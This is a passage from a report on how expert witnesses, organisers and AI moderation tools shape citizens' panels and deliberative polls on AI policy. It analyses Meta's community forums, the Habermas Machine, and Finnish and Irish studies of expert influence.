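The researchers conclude that the members remained responsible for the result. In a survey at the final session, 92% of the 65 members who responded named outside experts among their most important sources. The members said that advisers and others had mainly refined their ideas and had seldom suggested measures that were new to them. These answers are only moderately reassuring, because fewer than half the members responded and people can sincerely remember someone else's idea as their own. A record of every draft, showing who made each change,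 would be better evidence.

Members also learned the rules for the final vote only a few hours beforehand, and had to vote on 150 measures in 44 blocks of up to 13. The average member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures. All but one block passed, nearly all with at least 85% support.

Voting on measures as a block can hide a lot of opposition. Suppose a block contains ten measures, and each member opposes three of them but likes the other seven enough to accept the whole. If the objections are evenly spread, each measure would get 70% in a separate vote, but the block would get 100%.

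In *Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020), the French think tank Terra Nova defends heavy use of experts. It accepts that experts may hold sway over citizens, but argues that the alternative is to leave citizens under-informed. A panel writing rules for an AI model would face the same choice, because it too would need specialists to make its principles precise enough to use.

### Overseeing the organisers

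The French convention had three guarantors, whose job was to keep the process impartial. Even so, the observers saw one guarantor and members of the governance committee give the citizens personal opinions on some measures. One of the committee's co-chairs also spoke as an expert. The citizens didn't always follow the organisers, however. Several organisers encouraged them to put their proposals to a referendum, but between 60% and 80% voted against doing so for the technical measures.

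If an AI company appoints the oversight board that approves its witnesses, critics can make the same complaint about the board. Opposing groups could each nominate some of the board's members, but if each side can veto witnesses, both may remove their strongest opponents and leave the panel with bland testimony. Letting each side add a witness would be better. Even then, some affected groups, such as lonely teenagers, have no organisation to nominate anyone for them.

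A more direct check is to give two similar panels different but equally defensible sets of witnesses and compare the verdicts. Small panels are poorly suited to this because their verdicts vary too much by chance. If half the population supports a rule, support in two random panels of 20 could easily differ by 30 percentage points even if the witnesses had no effect. With 500 people in each panel, the equivalent gap is about 6 points, or somewhat more if people at the same table influence one another.

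### Letting participants choose the experts

In their Scottish study, Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of selecting witnesses by how much control they give participants. The best option is to let participants decide whom to approach, with letting them choose from a prepared list close behind. The worst is to have the body that commissioned the panel recommend the witnesses.

Whoever prepares the list of candidates still has some power. In 2016 a jury of 350 people in South Australia chose its witnesses on nuclear power and waste from 200 candidates, of whom a group of stakeholders had suggested 160 and the jurors had added 40. People who are new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may choose witnesses who agree with them. Several Australian panels dealt with this by having organisers choose the first day's speakers and letting participants choose later ones.

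The 2025 Dutch assembly let its members decide, as far as possible, what information they received and which experts they invited. According to the interior ministry's summary, it was hard to organise reliable and diverse information on such a polarised subject, but the members' relatively large say helped bring in different kinds of knowledge.

*Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, a Wynia's Week opinion piece hostile to the assembly, alleges that officials rejected some of the experts members proposed and used fact checks to undermine critical ones. It doesn't prove this, but the ministry isn't disinterested either, since it commissioned the evaluation and wrote the summary. A public log of every expert members requested, with a reason for each refusal, would let outsiders check whether the refusals were justified. Fact checks need a similar record, because staff can check every claim accurately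 and still be unfair if they check only one side.

In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik used a survey experiment about the Dutch assembly to test whether people trust experts' information more when told that the assembly's members chose the experts and the information they received. Half the respondents read that the members had made these choices. The other half read only that experts had informed the members.

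The experiment's question matters because a panel has little influence if outsiders think its organisers rigged it. But people may trust a panel that hasn't heard balanced evidence. A panel that invited only witnesses it already agreed with might look more independent to the public but be worse informed.

### When most experts lean the same way

Balance is harder to define when one view has much more expert support than the other. If 95 of 100 specialists agree on how a model stores information, a panel that hears one witness from each side may think the question is wide open. If it hears only from the majority, it can't find out why the others disagree. Organisers could invite both sides and tell the panel how many specialists hold each view and what the evidence is.

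What the specialists agree about also matters. If 95% of engineers say that deleting a conversation doesn't change a model already trained on it, a juror should probably believe them. She should be more cautious if 95% say companion chatbots are good for society, because people who dislike the technology are less likely to become engineers who build it.

Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that make them. If 80 of 100 qualified witnesses receive money from the industry and an organiser picks five at random, there is a 32% chance that all five receive industry money and a 74% chance that at least four do. Even a completely impartial organiser could therefore choose a one-sided group of witnesses.

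Panels should hear from company staff, who may be the only people who have seen data on how users behave. But each company witness should be paired with an independent researcher who has had time to examine the same data. This is better than inviting rival companies, because two developers may disagree about how a companion chatbot should behave, but both want permission to sell one. Company witnesses and researchers should disclose who pays them. Campaigners should too, because their organisations may raise more money if the public is worried.

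The Scottish organisers' difficulties suggest that independent witnesses will be harder to find than company ones. A company might offer a well-prepared speaker at a day's notice, while a university researcher has classes to teach. Panels on AI should therefore pay witnesses who have no employer to send them, preferably from a fund that the company doesn't control.

### AI tools that brief and moderate

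An AI model could take over several of these jobs at once, including writing the briefing, answering members' questions, moderating their discussion and drafting their conclusions. It could do this cheaply for thousands of people, but whoever chose and instructed the model would gain a new way to influence the result.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, where some helped to build the system. Participants each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes candidate group statements (32, for example), and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winner or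 the top few. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it through the same process.

In experiments, participants endorsed an AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, but the versions revised after participants' critiques gave minority opinions too much weight. A participant who saw only her own group's statement would have had trouble noticing this.

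The rule for combining preferences can decide the result by itself. An earlier version of the system used ratings instead of rankings, and its developers tried several rules. In this invented example, five people rate two statements out of ten:

| Statement | Ratings from four members | Rating from the fifth | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 each | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| B | 7 each | 5 | 33 | 5 |

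A rule that maximises total satisfaction chooses statement A, while one that protects the least satisfied person chooses B. Both rules are defensible, so the choice depends on values, and the members should probably make it themselves. Tessler and colleagues point out that an explicit rule is at least transparent, whereas a human mediator may not know how much weight she gives each person.

The language model that writes the candidates is much less transparent. If it never writes a statement that some members would have preferred, no voting rule can select that statement. Frazier's council would have the same problem with a narrow pool of constitutions, though it could at least see who had submitted them.

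A chatbot that answers members' questions might brief each of 40 members privately, responding to that person's worries. Opponents would not hear these briefings, so they could not object as they can when a human witness speaks to the whole panel. If the chatbot's answers leaned slightly in the same direction every time, no single conversation would look biased. The conflict of interest would be especially clear if a company's own model briefed a panel on the rules for that model.

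Organisers could reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer, publishing its instructions and keeping a log of its answers. Before the panel met, witnesses from each side could test the chatbot with difficult questions. During the panel, they could read anonymised conversations and correct mistakes in front of everyone. Members would have to agree to this, and some might ask fewer personal questions if they knew others would read them.

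Organisers could also put the members' questions to models from several developers and compare the answers. The panel could then investigate any large differences. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the briefing was fair, because models trained on much of the same text may share the same bias.

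## What happened when people questioned experts about AI

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how AI chatbots should behave and questioned panels of AI experts. Meta ran this Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy. The lab has since organised similar deliberative polls with Meta and other companies.

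### How Meta's 2023 forum worked

Meta chose the four countries, where it has many users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels, and a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people, and 39% attended. They put another 1,502 in a control group that was asked only to answer the two surveys, and 1,108 answered both.

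Participants received a 50-page pack about chatbots and the proposals they would discuss. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine whose reporter watched some of the groups, describes two sessions of about three hours each. Participants first talked in groups of 8 to 12, with no human moderator. Stanford's software gave each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompted people who hadn't spoken and intervened if someone was rude. Near the end, the groups wrote questions for the experts, and a panel of six answered the ones participants had voted for.

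The reporter saw one group discuss whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. One participant had no problem with it and mentioned *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, but then thought it might be less harmful than prostitution. The software sometimes held up discussion because many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, so their groups sat in silence until the time ran out.

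Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, covering twelve questions, none of them about children. The questions included how humanlike a chatbot should be and which sources it should use.

An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and also supplied many of the panellists, so the same people could influence both what participants read and what they heard. Chang and colleagues describe the panels as made up of competing experts, but in their account of the design they don't say who the experts were or what they disagreed about, so an outsider can't tell whether any panellist opposed companion chatbots, for example. The Scottish juries on wind farms were much smaller, but we know that every jury heard two witnesses on each side.

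### What the participants decided

The table gives the percentage of participants who supported five of the proposals, before and after the forum.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user is told and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
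| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Let users who are told do as they like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Participants cared a great deal about whether users know what a chatbot is doing. They became less willing to let it use past conversations secretly, and more willing to let it use them openly if users could delete them. But the share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to say in every response that it is a bot fell from 34% to 19%, while the share who preferred periodic reminders rose from 27% to 37%.

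Most of the majorities existed before anyone had questioned an expert. Across 36 questions that measured support for a single position in four countries, support crossed 50% in 22 of 144 cases, sometimes by only a point or two. An ordinary survey of the same people would therefore have given Meta the same majority about 85% of the time. The exceptions include some important design choices, such as whether chatbots should be humanlike. In Spain, the share who thought they should be rose from 38% to 54%.

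On romance with chatbots, more people opposed than supported letting users do as they like, and over 70% in each country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship. But in Germany, 78% supported the limit to friendship and 37% supported letting users do as they like. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the German participants supported both. They may have wanted chatbots to offer friendship by default and let adults choose romance. No proposal offered that combination, but a citizens' jury could have written one that did.

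German support for romantic use rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who didn't know or chose the middle of the scale fell from 24% to 12%, which accounts for the whole increase in support. Some individuals may have switched sides, but overall the forum seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds without winning over opponents of romantic use.

Who attends may matter more on this subject than what the experts tell them. Before the forum, support for a group of proposals that included romantic use of AI was about 20 to 40 percentage points higher among Americans aged 44 and under than among older Americans. American men were about 20 points more supportive than women both before and after the forum. Deliberation changed overall American support by half a point.

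The discussions also gave a different impression from the votes. BIT, which wrote the educational materials and analysed a sample of the conversations, found that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romance between people and chatbots, but in the survey, opposition was highest in Germany. Brazil was the only country where a majority still thought, after the forum, that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way, even if they hadn't been told they were talking to one. People who speak up about romance may have stronger feelings than those who stay quiet, so a company that relied on a summary of the conversations could adopt a different rule from one that counted votes.

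### Participants compared with controls

Opinions can also change between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with the forum. People may see something in the news, or simply think harder about a question the second time. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

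The table applies this to four results. Each figure is an average on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Proposal and country | Participants | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations secretly, US | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Use them if users are told and can delete them, Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| Be humanlike even if users aren't told, Germany | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.53 → 3.02 | −0.19 (not significant) |
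| Let users who are told do as they like, including romance, Germany | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.83 → 4.76 | +0.60 |

American participants' support for the secret use of past conversations fell by almost a point, but support among the controls, who received no briefing, also fell by more than a third as much. German participants' support for secretly humanlike chatbots fell by 0.69 points, which was statistically significant on its own. Support among the controls fell by 0.50 points, so the forum may have caused little of the change.

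The forum had seven statistically significant effects in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the US. With 36 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two per country. Spain's results are therefore good evidence that the forum changed opinions, while the American results are much less clear. But the effect on secret use of past conversations was negative in all four countries and significant in three, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

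Germany's results are also a problem because German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the US. The largest gap was on romantic use, which participants supported 1.1 points less than controls. A group that happens to start unusually low will often move back towards the average when it answers again. The German participants moved towards the controls but still ended up slightly less supportive, so this result is weak evidence that the forum made them more accepting of romance with chatbots.

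*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of data from Meta's forums, reports that the organisers randomly assigned people to the two groups. This should have made the groups alike, but only 39% of those invited attended the weekend forum, while 74% of the controls answered the second survey. People who attend such events may be more open to changing their minds. The organisers could have checked this by also sending the second survey to people who were invited but didn't attend, and then comparing everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, which would have kept the groups comparable.

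Chang and colleagues say the weighted results generalise to each country's population. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but not for an interest in talking about AI. Only about 9% of the people YouGov interviewed took part. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Users and non-users mostly agreed, but American users were 20 to 30 points more supportive of letting people use chatbots however they like.

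The controls also received no briefing, had no discussion and heard no experts, so the comparison measures only the combined effect. Suppose the briefing raised support for a proposal by 0.4 points, the discussion raised it by 0.3 and the experts lowered it by 0.1. The measured effect would be a rise of 0.6, the same as if the experts had raised support by 0.6 and nothing else had mattered. To isolate the experts' effect, the organisers would have needed another group that had everything except the expert panels.

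### Whether participants followed one another

Goyal and colleagues asked whether everyone had moved in the same direction or whether the forum had changed who agreed with whom. They used Kendall's tau, comparing every pair of participants to see whether the one who was more supportive before the forum was still more supportive afterwards. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs.

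Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If an expert persuades each of them to raise their rating by one point, all three pairs keep their order and tau is 1. If the first person instead moves from 2 to 6 and the others don't change their ratings, one pair reverses and two don't, so tau falls to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

In the 2023 forum, tau was lower among participants than among controls on 93% of the questions. In Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds, the figure was 97%. Participants evidently didn't all shift by the same amount in the direction an expert wanted. This makes the crudest kind of capture less likely, but not every kind. In the example, the person who jumped from 2 to 6 may have been the only one who believed a misleading witness.

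The control group's opinions consistently converged between the two surveys, while participants' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reported that participants' views often moved towards consensus. Some of that movement would probably have happened without the forum.

Goyal and colleagues also studied the transcripts of a 2021 event on politics and the climate, with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. An AI model coded 6,232 statements. When more people in a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, especially when speakers gave good reasons. This tendency was slightly weaker among people who hadn't spoken on the topic. Whether an argument was new to the group made no comparable difference.

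This study can't prove that the speeches caused the changes, since people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because their group was already starting to support it. But it suggests that participants listen to one another as well as to the experts, so an organiser who balances the witnesses balances only part of what participants hear.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses four American deliberative polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 forum, as a standard for judging how AI models influence people's opinions. If Meta's briefing or panel leaned one way, a model that leaned the same way could look like a good influence. Another reason for caution is that few of the effects in the US were significant, so some of the changes among the 393 American participants may have had nothing to do with deliberation.

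### What people learned

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the 2023 forum. They improved most on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", which is to produce false or nonsensical statements. Their scores remained low on the kinds of data that companies use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

| Correct answers (%) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
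|---|---|---|---|---|
| What hallucination means | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| How chatbots work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What data trains the models | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

After the forum, 16 of the 20 scores (five questions in each of four countries) were still below 50%, although the briefing materials contained all the answers. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single correct answer, scores rose most where fewer people answered "don't know". They think participants were mostly learning new things rather than correcting false beliefs.

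People can sensibly decide whether a chatbot should pretend to be human without knowing what data trained it. They need to know more to answer the questions about past conversations. A participant who supports using past conversations "to improve the experience" may picture a chatbot that remembers her allergies, and not realise that the company might also train its next model on what she wrote. The survey had no question about this, so strong support doesn't show that people understood what they were agreeing to.

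Meta announced that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure appears to come from the knowledge test, since the share of correct answers about hallucination rose by 20.5 points in Germany. The share of participants supporting or opposing any policy proposal changed by no more than about 16 points.

Two years later, people again learned AI terms more easily than how the technology works. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 Americans who took part in a Meta forum on AI glasses in November 2025. The share who could identify a description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

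### Why views of AI became more favourable

At several forums, the lab also asked whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives, combining questions about everyday life, work and personal life. The percentage who thought so rose in every country.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
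| 2023 | US | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | US | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Ten increases out of ten are unlikely to be chance. One explanation is that people dislike what they don't understand, and became more positive once they had learned about it. But a technology company also helped to organise all of these events, so the briefings or panels may have dwelt on what the technology can do for people. The published results don't show why people became more positive, partly because Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on the policy proposals but not on this question.

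A third explanation is that many participants tried a chatbot. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something like it rose from 60% to 71%, and there were similar increases in the other countries. People who found a chatbot helpful might well feel better about AI, whatever the experts said.

The participants remained critical. In 2023 the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%, and support for secretly using people's conversations fell. A panel that had simply adopted its sponsor's views would probably not have shifted this way. It is harder to say that their views became more accurate, because few of the statements had an agreed answer.

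Opinions about whether AI reduces loneliness moved in opposite directions at two forums. In 2023, the share of participants who thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely rose in all four countries, from 44% to 54% in Spain but hardly at all in Brazil. CDDRL reported that agreement with a similar statement fell at the 2024 forum. The countries were different and the subject had changed from chatbots to AI agents, so both groups may have responded reasonably to what they heard. But if informed people can move in either direction, a developer shouldn't treat one forum's opinion about loneliness as what everyone would think if they knew more.

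Events outside the forums may affect participants' views more than the forums do. Before deliberating, 50% of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 38% in 2025. The 2025 group was still less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group had been at the start. These were different people, so some of the gap may be chance. But a rule based on considered judgements from 2023 may no longer reflect what a similar panel would want.

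### Later forums with AI companies

Meta's next forum on AI, in October 2024, had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of 1,033 people answered the surveys, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants considered 19 proposals, mostly about how far AI agents should adapt to each user and act without being asked.

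Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* summarises the result as broad support for personalised AI with transparency and user controls. CDDRL's summary puts more weight on the conditions. Participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They were also less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear. Both summaries are consistent with the results, but a product team that read only Meta's might turn memory on for everyone and put the option to turn it off in a settings menu.

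In November 2025 Meta held its forum on AI glasses, with Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* giving a total of 550 participants in the US and India. The American results include some large changes:

| Proposal about AI glasses | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18% | 16% | 55% | 73% |
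| They capture something only when the user tells them to | 73% | 86% | 9% | 3% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people may use them there | 63% | 80% | 21% | 9% |
| There are no rules about using them in public | 36% | 24% | 48% | 65% |

After the forum, 68% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, based on social norms, and 65% opposed having no rules, so at least a third of participants held both views. They may have thought of social norms as a kind of rule. In the discussions, many worried about strangers who don't want to be recorded, but none of the options on who should decide (users, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody) gave a say to the people being filmed.

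The lab's report compares the participants' opinions with a control group's only before the event, so these changes include any that would have happened without it. Still, opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points, more than the controls' opinions typically moved in 2023.

The forum also briefed people with an AI chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials. It was available before the discussions, and 57% of the American participants used it. Limiting the chatbot to these materials makes it less likely to introduce new errors, but it would repeat any bias in them. Stanford's software moderated the discussions, and 87% found the event valuable. However, 20% agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which doesn't establish that it did.

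In the same month, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents, which had 503 participants from the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of the people who checked the briefing materials. They came from Indian universities, the Collective Intelligence Project, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights. Some of them also answered participants' questions.

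Using several sponsors and outside reviewers makes it harder for any one company to control the result. But the guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that agents will be on sale.

Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finishing. They also liked agents that adapt to the user's culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it rather than guess from their language or location. The lab and Meta summarise these findings without percentages.

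The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey had reached much the same conclusion about approval without any expert panels. Experts may not change many people's minds about wanting control over their own money. They would probably be more useful in designing approval requests that users read before approving.

The lab planned a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda. If it is as large as the first, it could include a group that skips the expert sessions.

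### AI in government and the law

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance when they apply for a job or a home. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use AI systems.

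The timing was good, because Colorado was still working out how to apply the law. *AI policy group makes recommendations* (Birkeland, 2026) reported on a task force's proposals in March 2026. But 52 people can give only a rough idea of what Coloradans think, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A simple comparison of the Colorado participants with their controls after the event would have a margin of about 18 points.

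A poll like this one needs experts more than a poll about companion chatbots does. Most people know from experience what loneliness is like, but few know whether a landlord's software rejected their application, or which company could have fixed the error. It would also be easier to decide which witnesses count as opposed, since developers, landlords, employers and tenants' groups want different things from the law.

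Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll, with a control group, on three government uses of AI: deciding where to resettle refugees, assigning people to a welfare-to-work programme, and granting parole. After learning more about these uses, participants were on the whole more supportive of using AI for them.

This result makes it less likely that views of AI become more favourable only when people discuss a technology company's products. It isn't fully independent evidence, because Fishkin and Alice Siu of the Stanford lab were among the researchers and the method was the same. It also doesn't show that knowledge alone makes people more supportive, since what they learn matters too. A panel that spent the day hearing about prisoners whom an algorithm had wrongly kept in jail would have learned a lot about AI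 in parole decisions, and might well have become less supportive of it.

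## Experiments on whether expert testimony changes participants' conclusions

Surveys before and after a single event can show that participants changed their minds, but not whether other witnesses would have led them to different conclusions, because everyone heard the same testimony. To find that out, researchers have to give similar people different testimony, or the same testimony in a different order, and compare their conclusions.

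### What to vary and what to measure

Changing only the order of the witnesses is a subtler test than changing the witnesses themselves. Two similar panels that hear all the same witnesses end up with the same information, and the speaking order isn't evidence about whether, say, a companion chatbot is safe. A lasting difference between the panels' conclusions would therefore be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the first speakers had framed the issue in a way later speakers couldn't undo.

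Researchers can also survey people after each stage. A change of opinion right after the testimony suggests that the witnesses influenced people, while a change after the small-group discussions suggests that the other participants did. But the stages come in a fixed order, and someone who changed her mind after the testimony has less reason to change it again after the discussions. Researchers can separate the two effects more clearly by randomly assigning some people to receive only information and others to receive information and then discuss it.

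None of these comparisons fully separates informing from capture, since different facts should sometimes lead to different rules. It would help to ask each panel member what share of the chatbot's users she thinks become dependent and what share she would accept. Testimony about the evidence should mostly change her first answer. If similar people heard different sets of scientific witnesses and ended up willing to accept very different risks, the witnesses probably influenced their values as well as their factual beliefs.

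### Health experts first, or lawyers first

Over a weekend in March 2021, 70 people in Finland met online to discuss the country's COVID-19 restrictions. Leino, Kulha and colleagues divided them into two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other (*Expert hearings in mini-publics*, 2022). On Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned an epidemiologist and a doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response. On Sunday, the pairs of experts swapped groups.

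The participants decided on their questions in groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator. The experts then had about two minutes to answer each question, and the groups discussed the answers. There were no lectures or briefing materials.

The two pairs of experts presented the issue differently. The legal and social experts were more critical of strict, compulsory measures and stressed basic rights and inequality. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules, and treated the law mainly as a tool for controlling the disease. Leino and colleagues expected the health experts to increase support for restrictions and the legal and social experts to reduce it. They also expected whichever pair spoke first to have more influence.

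Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5 when they signed up in February and again at the end of each day.

| Statement | Experts heard first | February score | Change by Saturday evening | Change on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has unnecessarily violated basic rights | Legal and social | 1.69 | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| | Health | 2.00 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Containment should rely on clear restrictions and orders, not recommendations | Legal and social | 3.91 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
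| | Health | 3.43 | +0.46 | −0.63 |
| Protecting hospitals and preventing cases matters most, even at a high cost | Legal and social | 4.12 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| | Health | 3.89 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

Only two of these twelve changes are statistically significant, and both are in the group that heard the health experts first. Its members moved towards strict rules by Saturday evening, then moved back after hearing the legal and social experts. This would be expected if people lean towards whichever experts they have just heard, but the group that heard the experts in the opposite order shows no such pattern. Both changes also depend on the same Saturday survey, so if the first group's answers were high that evening by chance, both would be misleading.

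The participants also rated five kinds of restriction, such as closing schools and limiting bars' opening hours, from 0 to 10. Adding these ratings gives an index from 0 to 50.

| Experts heard first | February score | Change by Saturday evening | Change on Sunday | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and social | 37.45 | +2.40 | +0.34 | +2.74 |
| Health | 35.03 | +1.74 | +0.66 | +2.40 |

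The groups' changes differed by only 0.66 points by Saturday evening and 0.31 points on Sunday, and neither difference was significant. Each time, support rose more in the group that had just heard the legal and social experts, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The overall rise in support may have had little to do with the event. Infections increased between February and March, and a separate sample of 131 people who answered the survey in March averaged 38.91, almost exactly the same as the participants' final average.

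### How large an effect the Finnish study could have missed

A small study can easily miss a real effect. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. The smallest difference that two equal groups can detect this reliably is about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ number of people in each group)

standard deviations. With 35 people in each group, that is 0.67 standard deviations. The February scores on the restrictions index had a standard deviation of 11.46 points. If changes in the score varied as much as the scores themselves, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 7.7 points, equivalent to everyone in one group raising all five of their ratings by about 1.5 points more than the other group.

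The study was somewhat more sensitive than this, because people's changes varied less than their starting scores. The published standard errors imply that it could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points by Saturday evening. They also imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in total change, the best measure of a lasting order effect, that runs from about 3.5 points in favour of the group that heard the legal and social experts first to about 2.8 points in favour of the other group. A large order effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible and could decide the vote if a panel were evenly divided over a restriction.

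By Sunday evening everyone had heard both pairs of experts, so the final result can only show whether the order of testimony mattered, not what would have happened on a panel that heard only one side. The Saturday results are closer to a test of that, because each group had heard only one pair. But that was a single session of 10 to 13 questions, and the participants had seen the weekend's schedule, so they probably knew that other experts were coming. A panel that heard only health experts for several weekends might well have changed its views more.

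The format may also have limited the experts' influence. Leino and colleagues point out that participants got answers to their own questions, rather than hearing what the experts or organisers thought they needed to know. The researchers think a lecture or an information sheet might have encouraged less critical thinking. Meta's forums and many citizens' assemblies use briefing materials, so the Finnish result is less reassuring about them.

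The participants weren't typical either. Of the 6,000 people invited, 261 filled in the first survey. Among those who took part, 64% were highly educated, compared with 23% of the population. People with more education may find it easier to question a professor, and these participants had also lived with the pandemic for a year.

### Whether members talk about what the experts talked about

The Finnish experts influenced participants' questions but had little measurable effect on their conclusions. For example, people asked the lawyer about emergency powers and the epidemiologist about virus variants. This was partly because the facilitators encouraged participants to ask questions that each expert could answer.

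In *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher looked for the same kind of influence in the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018. They transcribed more than 380,000 words from its recorded sessions on abortion, ageing, climate change and referendums. The transcripts covered 64 expert presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening addresses. They used a statistical model to group words that tended to occur together into topics, such as pensions or housing in the sessions on ageing, and to estimate how much of each session was about each topic.

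The more an expert talked about a topic, the more it came up in the question sessions that followed. If an expert spent almost a whole presentation on one topic, the study's statistical model predicts that the topic would take up about half of a later question session (confidence interval 40% to 70%). The other items on the agenda had no such effect. Müller and colleagues conclude that experts structure the discussion without dominating it.

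That conclusion seems a little too reassuring, because the transcripts of the question sessions include the experts' answers, which probably make up most of the words. In four sessions that the researchers checked by hand, 50 questions and their answers filled 18,500 words, an average of 370 words per question. An expert's long answer about pensions therefore adds to the evidence that members took up that topic. Nobody recorded the members' private discussions at their tables, where an expert's topic might have dominated or hardly come up.

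Members can also take up an expert's topic without agreeing with the expert. A member who says "your estimate of the cost looks far too low", for example, has taken up the topic of cost. The assembly's climate recommendations, which all reflected experts' proposals, are more direct evidence of influence.

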